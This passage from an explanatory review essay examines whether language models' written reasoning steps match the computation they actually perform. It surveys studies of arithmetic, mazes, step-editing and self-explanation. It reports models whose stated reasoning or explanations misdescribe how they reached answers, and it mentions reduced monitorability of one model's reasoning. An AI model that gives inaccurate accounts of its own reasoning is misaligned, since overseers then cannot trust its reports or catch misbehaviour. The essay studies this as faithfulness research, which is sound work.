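Written steps can also be useful without being theoretically necessary. Addition and multiplication both belong to TC⁰, so a suitable transformer could do either silently at any length. When a model needs written steps for multiplication, the reason is what it has learned or its limited size, not a general limit of transformers.

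### What a network can represent and what it learns

*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the algorithm a model states can differ from the one it runs. In the paper's main task, the network is given a list of links between 2n points. The links form either one large loop or two separate loops of n points each, and the network has to determine whether two given points are connected.

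With enough written steps, a transformer can represent a solution that starts at one point and follows the links. Learning that solution from question-and-answer examples is much harder. Any n − 1 links look the same whether there is one loop or two, so a network that considers fewer than n links gets no feedback that it is getting closer to the solution. A network with 10 million parameters failed to learn the task within 100,000 training steps once n reached 7.

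For a version of the task, and under some technical assumptions, Abbe and colleagues prove that a network trained from scratch still fails as n grows if it has room to write but nothing in the training shows it what to write. Examples of useful intermediate steps help, because each step depends on only a few tokens and is easy to learn. The layout of the steps also matters. With a scratchpad in which each state built on the one before, networks trained to add numbers with up to 10 digits could add numbers with 18. With another layout, they went from 4 digits to 26.

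A proof that written steps can carry out an algorithm doesn't show that a particular model uses them to do so. The model may never have learned the algorithm, or it may have learned another way to benefit from writing tokens.

### When is the written algorithm the one the model runs?

There is a good case that a model is running the algorithm it writes if all of the following are true:

- The task is too long for the model to do silently.
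- Each step depends on earlier written results, which the model can't easily get from the question.
- Changing a written result changes the later steps and the answer as the algorithm predicts.

The first condition is not enough by itself, as Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) show with mazes in *Beyond Semantics*. They trained networks to find a path through a 30-by-30 grid. Some learned only from solutions, while others learned to write out a search by A*, a standard algorithm for finding short paths, before giving the path. A third group trained on shuffled searches, so that each maze came with the search from an unrelated maze.

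| Text before the solution in training | Correct paths | Correct paths preceded by a valid search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | – |
| A search of the same maze | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| A search of an unrelated maze | 83.3% | 0% |

The networks needed to write something before they could find paths reliably, but the text didn't have to be a search of the maze they were solving. On an unfamiliar type of maze, the network trained on unrelated searches solved 11.7%, while the one trained on matching searches solved none. The text written by the network trained on unrelated searches looks like A*, but it can't be the algorithm that network uses to find the path.

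It is unclear how the unrelated text helps. It might give the network more positions at which to do computation that it doesn't write out. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* proves that meaningless padding can't take a fixed-depth transformer beyond TC⁰, but that limit applies to problems whose inputs can grow without bound. These mazes were all the same size, so the limit doesn't rule out this explanation.

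The network trained on correct searches might still have used them, since nearly all its correct paths followed a valid search. But in a separate experiment with fewer training mazes, the share of correct paths that followed a valid search fell from 87.9% on mazes like those in training to 51.8% on the hardest ones. Nearly half the correct paths on the hardest mazes therefore followed a search with at least one error. Changing a step in a valid search and checking whether the path changes would be a better test of whether the network uses the search than checking whether the search is valid.

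*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) tested on a much larger scale whether errors carry through to the answer. Jia and Mu took problems that their main model, Gemma-2-9B, had solved correctly, altered one step of the solution, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. When they altered a number in a solution to a school word problem, the model reached a wrong answer only 3.9% of the time, compared with 64.5% on harder arithmetic with several operations. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were about 12% and 78%.

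The size of the alteration made little difference, even though a larger one might be easier for the model to notice. On the same task, adding 1 to a number and more than doubling it gave rates within 4 percentage points of each other. The relevance of the alteration mattered more. Changing numbers in the harder arithmetic had much more effect than changing them in logic or counting problems, perhaps because the model could ignore them there.

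The pattern fits the first two conditions. On an easy problem, the model can recompute a step or reach the answer without it, whereas on a hard one it depends more on what it has written. However, this test is less strict than looking for 76 in the addition example, because it counts any wrong answer as an error that carried through, even one that doesn't follow from the altered step. Correct answers are even harder to interpret. Depending on the instructions given to the language model that classified them, between 4.0% and 89.2% were cases where the model had silently ignored the error instead of correcting it.

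Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, edited the reasoning steps written by Qwen3-4B and checked whether its final answer changed as predicted. Each prompt contained facts about made-up names, such as "The friend of Dax is Wug", and a question that required two to six lookups. The model wrote the name it reached at each step. The prompt also contained the facts needed to continue from a different name, so they could predict the exact answer that should follow from changing one step. The model gave that answer 88.2% of the time.

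The researchers also left the text unchanged and replaced only the model's internal activity at the written name with activity from a run that reached the other name. This produced the predicted answer 76.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% when they put the same activity at a random position. They conclude that editing text overstates how much a model depends on its steps. Part of the difference between editing text and replacing activity may come from the replacement method. Replacing the activity for the original fact in the prompt, which should have been about as effective as possible, worked only 83% of the time. The researchers also made the replacement at layer 8, after earlier layers had processed the original name.

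The difference between the two tests was 20.2 percentage points for questions with two lookups and 6.6 for questions with six. This agrees with Jia and Mu's claim that models have more ways to bypass a written step when the problem is easy. But in the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, replacing internal activity produced the predicted answer 68.4% of the time with two lookups and 29.7% with six. A problem can therefore be hard for a model without making the model rely on its written steps, so the third condition needs its own test.

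### Each step is still silent

Even when all three conditions hold, the written algorithm describes how results pass from one step to the next, not how the network produces each result. To write the 8 in 86, the network has to find the 2, the 5 and the carried 1 in the text and add them inside forward passes. The edit test can show that the sum depends on the carry, but not how the network adds the digits. Quirke and colleagues could switch the carries in their small addition networks, but even there they say they did not establish whether any single attention head selects the digit that decides the carry.

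A written step can also be too large for the network to compute without writing out intermediate results, so a correct scratchpad has to divide the work into steps that the network can already do. Zhu and colleagues had a model find the path with the largest total across a grid of numbers, recording the best total for each cell. Each new total required choosing the larger of two earlier ones and adding a number. The researchers then merged neighbouring results, so that producing the next one could take three such operations. After this change, they could still usually read the correct next result from the network's activity if it had one or two digits, but almost never if it was longer.

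### Steps before the answer and accounts after it

The sentence "I carried the 1" can affect a model's answer only if the model writes it before answering. If it comes afterward, it can only report how the model got there, as Haiku's reply about 36 + 59 did. As a check on their method, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane replaced activity after the model had given its answer, and this never changed the answer.

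An account written afterwards can still be accurate, and a scratchpad makes this easier. If a model has written out the steps for 29 + 57 and used the carry, it can answer "how did you get 86?" by reading its own working, without access to its internal activity. Its account is then as accurate as that working, and may include steps that the model wrote but did not use.

The model might also ignore its working and give the textbook account instead. To test this, a researcher could let it finish the sum, change the written carry to 0 while leaving the answer as 86, and then ask whether it had carried a 1. The model would reply no, or point out that the working contradicts the answer, if it reads its working, but would reply yes without mentioning the altered carry if it relies on the question or the answer.

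## Does the gap narrow with larger models and reasoning training?

A larger or better-trained model may make fewer mistakes in a procedure it can state, but that doesn't make its account of its own method more accurate. Haiku added 36 and 59 correctly but explained its method incorrectly, so better arithmetic would not have corrected the explanation. Showing that both gaps narrow therefore requires separate evidence for each.

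### Adding numbers with up to 100 digits

*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested how well leading models add. For each length from 1 to 100 digits, the researchers made 100 sums of two random numbers of that length and asked, "What is A + B? Write just the answer." Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer for all six models that had no tools (GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.1). Most already made some mistakes at 20 digits. Larger models generally did better, and GPT-5 still got roughly 70% or more of the sums right at nearly every length.

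Two kinds of mistake account for most of the errors. In a misalignment error, the model shifts one number relative to the other. The sum of 555555 and 123456 is 679011, but a model that moves the first number one place to the left gets 5679006. In a close carry error, the model gets a carry wrong where a column adds to 9 or 10, the sums on either side of the threshold for carrying. For 10 + 19, it might answer 39 because it carried from a ones column that adds to 9.

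| Model | Errors of these two kinds | More common kind |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | Close carry |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | Misalignment |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | Misalignment |

These are shares of each model's errors, so they don't show which model adds best.

Some misalignment seems to come from how models tokenize numbers. GPT-5's tokenizer splits a long number into groups of three digits from the left, so any one or two remaining digits form a shorter token at the end. The model was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which leaves no shorter token. But models that tokenize each digit separately made more misalignment errors overall, so the grouping can't be the only cause.

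The carry errors look more like random slips. About a fifth of columns in a random sum add to 9 or 10. If a model gets each of these wrong independently with probability p, it gets all n of them right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1%, the model would get them all right in about 96% of 20-digit sums and 82% of 100-digit sums. The formula fitted Gemma 3 27B's errors well and the other models' less well, partly because several of them were more reliable near the end of the number.

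The same pattern of accumulating errors explains many failures on the Tower of Hanoi, but it doesn't show that the models were carrying out column addition. A model that writes the highest digit first has to anticipate carries from the right, and any method that does this imperfectly will tend to fail where a column adds to 9 or 10. Bie and colleagues also didn't ask the models to explain addition, so their results measure only execution, not the gap between explanation and execution.

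A model's size clearly isn't the main requirement for adding well. Quirke and colleagues scored 180 public language models on sums of up to 15 digits, and only 7% reached the top score. The best of their own small networks, trained only on arithmetic, almost never made a mistake. Bie and colleagues tested only models from 2025 or earlier, so the error rates they found are a poor guide to the leading models of late 2026.

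### Stating a strategy and carrying it out

*Scaffolding the Strategist* (Singh, 2026) compared GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-5-mini, which reasons before it answers. The questions were about a market where two firms choose their locations and prices, and customers weigh price against distance. Three asked the model to infer something hidden, such as a rival's costs, from what it could observe. GPT-5.2 judged whether each answer identified the right principle and whether it applied that principle correctly.

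| Model | Right principle | Correct execution | Reported "gap" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.6% (8 of 27) | 0% (0 of 27) | 29.6% (8 of 27) |
| GPT-5-mini | 37.0% (10 of 27) | 18.5% (5 of 27) | 29.6% (8 of 27) |

The reasoning model carried out the principle correctly in more answers, but it's not clear that the gap narrowed. The last column, which is the same for both models, seems to count answers that identified the right principle without carrying it out. If so, only two of GPT-5-mini's ten correct statements led to correct execution, and its other three correct executions came without a correct statement.

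The sample is also very small. The 27 answers come from three questions, each asked three times in each of three wordings. Even if the answers were independent, a difference as large as 0 versus 5 would arise by chance about 5% of the time.

Singh also tried a prompt that told the models to state the principles, make predictions from them and only then decide. With this prompt, GPT-5-mini's rates for stating and executing were both 25.9%, and Singh concludes that the gap had fully closed. But the rates became equal partly because the model identified the right principle less often than before, and the paper's own gap figure was still 14.8%, or 4 answers in 27.

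More reasoning didn't always help. On a question about whether customers' travel costs rose in proportion to distance or to its square, GPT-5-mini scored 4.22 out of 10 and GPT-4.1-mini scored 8.61. GPT-5-mini checked the data correctly and then chose the wrong category. This is a fairly clear case of a model not following its own written reasoning, although it is only one question.

### Do larger models describe their own decisions better?

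*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* offers the best evidence that the gap narrows. It tested ten Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. In one task, a model labelled a film review as positive or negative, edited the review to get the opposite label, then labelled the edited version. If the label changed, the model had correctly predicted its own answer. In the other task, the model decided whether one sentence follows from another.

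| Model | Label changed, film reviews | Label changed, sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 3.0% | 22.4% |
| Llama 8B | 79.9% | 64.8% |
| Llama 70B | 82.4% | 87.2% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 16.6% | 52.8% |
| Qwen 7B | 64.8% | 80.0% |
| Qwen 32B | 92.0% | 94.7% |
| Qwen 72B | 94.0% | 93.7% |

These figures are for the simplest of three prompts. Across all settings, each doubling in model size came with an increase of about 12 percentage points, but Qwen gained almost nothing between 32 and 72 billion parameters.

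It is less clear that the larger models had more self-knowledge. In the paper's example, the model changes a review that calls a film "dull, predictable" into one that calls it "engaging, enjoyable". That edit would change almost any reader's verdict, just as o3's choice of the largest available house would work for almost any way of predicting prices. A small model might fail because it can't write a convincing positive review. The study didn't test whether a model's own edits change its label more often than another model's edits do, which would be necessary to separate self-knowledge from general ability.

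*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* did include a control of this kind, comparing a model's explanations with those of different models that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations were more useful for predicting its decisions, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that models have some knowledge of what affects their own decisions. The explanations became more useful with size across six Qwen 3 models and tended to do so in the Gemma 3 family, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend. More reasoning brought little further benefit.

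Seriously misleading explanations, after which all five predictor models were wrong, followed a similar pattern. Their share fell from 15.1% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 7.4% for the 32-billion-parameter one, and was 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women. Its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures, but the model swerved when the researchers swapped the men and the women. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

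None of this tests whether a model can describe a calculation. No one appears to have published a repeat of the 36 + 59 test on the leading models of 2026, so it is unknown whether their explanations would still include carrying the 1, or whether those explanations would now match how they compute the sum.

### What reasoning training changes

Developers usually train models to reason by having them write out their steps at length and rewarding them when the final answer is correct. As with any scratchpad, the written steps can improve execution and give the model something accurate to report afterwards. But the model can receive the reward even if its answer didn't come from those steps.

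Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, measured how often a model's total in two-digit multiplication depended on its written working. For 23 × 47, the working would contain the products 161 and 920, which add to 1081. The researchers changed one product by up to 9 and checked whether the model's total changed by the same amount. They used the results to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to recognise when a total depended on the written products.

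In 23.6% of problems for Qwen3-8B and 15.8% for Gemma2-9B, the working added up but the probe indicated that the total hadn't come from it. Hong and colleagues describe these answers as direct recall, which may be too specific, because a model that ignored the altered product and redid the multiplication would be classified the same way. Qwen3-8B solved more of the problems than Gemma2-9B, but its working matched its computation less well.

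The researchers then trained the models with rewards for both correct answers and agreement between the working and the probe. With the best training method for each model and task, the agreement score rose by an average of 25.5% relative to its starting value. In multiplication, the models changed how they computed, so that their totals depended more on the products they had written. In two other tasks, combining facts and disclosing the influence of a hint, the models mainly changed what they reported. Improvements carried over between those two tasks but not between either of them and multiplication.

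Developers can therefore make a model's account of its computation more accurate by changing either the account or the computation. For silent addition, they could train the model to describe its two paths, or train it to carry digits so that the textbook account becomes correct. Ordinary reasoning training isn't designed to do either.

Reasoning might also help a model state a rule that it learned from examples. The model could write out its answers to several invented inputs and infer the rule from them, as an outside observer would. The stated rule could then be correct, but it would be based on the model's answers and not on access to the process that produced them.

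Models may be getting better at computing without writing out the steps. In *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Baert (2026) gave OpenAI's models long chains of small calculations and let them write only the final number. At a 50% success rate, GPT-6 Astra could complete chains about four times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol and seven times as long as GPT-4. Baert then noticed that Astra could sometimes predict the result without doing every step. In versions designed to prevent this, all the models did worse, but Astra still led by a factor of about three. This is one person's informal test, and it doesn't show whether reasoning training caused the improvement.

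Some recent models can also use meaningless text to compute. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, another forum post, reports that adding filler, such as a row of numbers, before the answer raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on fairly easy competition problems from 45% to 51%. Earlier work found no such benefit in models released before 2024.

If models keep doing more computation silently, fewer problems will be too long for them to solve without written steps. A later model might not need the scratchpad that today's model depends on, even if the text looks the same. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports lower monitorability for GPT-6 Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that misbehaviour is harder to detect from Astra's written reasoning.

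### Separating size from everything else

Most comparisons between older and newer models can't isolate the effect of size, because developers change several things at once and often don't publish model sizes.

| Comparison | What may differ besides size |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-5 on long sums | Reasoning training, and working that the user doesn't see |
| GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini on the market questions | Reasoning training and other training |
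| GPT-3 and GPT-4 on stating rules in ArticulateRules | Training to follow instructions |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on silent calculation | Training, and possibly architecture |
| Qwen 2.5 models on editing reviews | Relatively little, since they belong to one family |

Astra's architecture could matter a great deal. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes a change called recurrent depth, which lets a network apply the same layers to a token more than once. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki said the company would share more details later. According to Baert, he also said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, so the number of layers alone may not explain Astra's longer silent calculations.

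Tools can hide a model's limits. Bie and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with the ability to run code, and it did much better on long sums, usually by writing a short Python script. The remaining errors came from not using the tool or from copying its result incorrectly. As with the programs that models wrote for the Tower of Hanoi, the procedure was executed by running code, and the network itself was unchanged.

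These problems make it hard to test Zhang's claim that explaining and executing are separate because of how transformers work. If the claim is right, the separation should persist at every scale. The errors on long sums fit this prediction, but a small, constant chance of getting each carry wrong would also produce them. Quirke and colleagues' networks are evidence against a general limit on execution, and Hong and colleagues' results suggest that training can bring a model's computation closer to the steps it writes without making the model larger.

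Zhang's prediction fits the evidence on self-accounts better, since the leading proprietary models showed no clear improvement with scale. But those results concern decisions about patients, employees and moral dilemmas, and the models could have failed to improve because training never rewarded accurate accounts. A fairer test would use one family of models with the same training and no tools, and would measure at each size how well they add, how well they explain addition and whether their accounts of how they add match their circuits. If the mismatch shrank steadily with size, Zhang's prediction would be wrong. If it stayed the same while addition improved, the result would be consistent with the prediction for self-accounts, though the cause could still be training rather than architecture.
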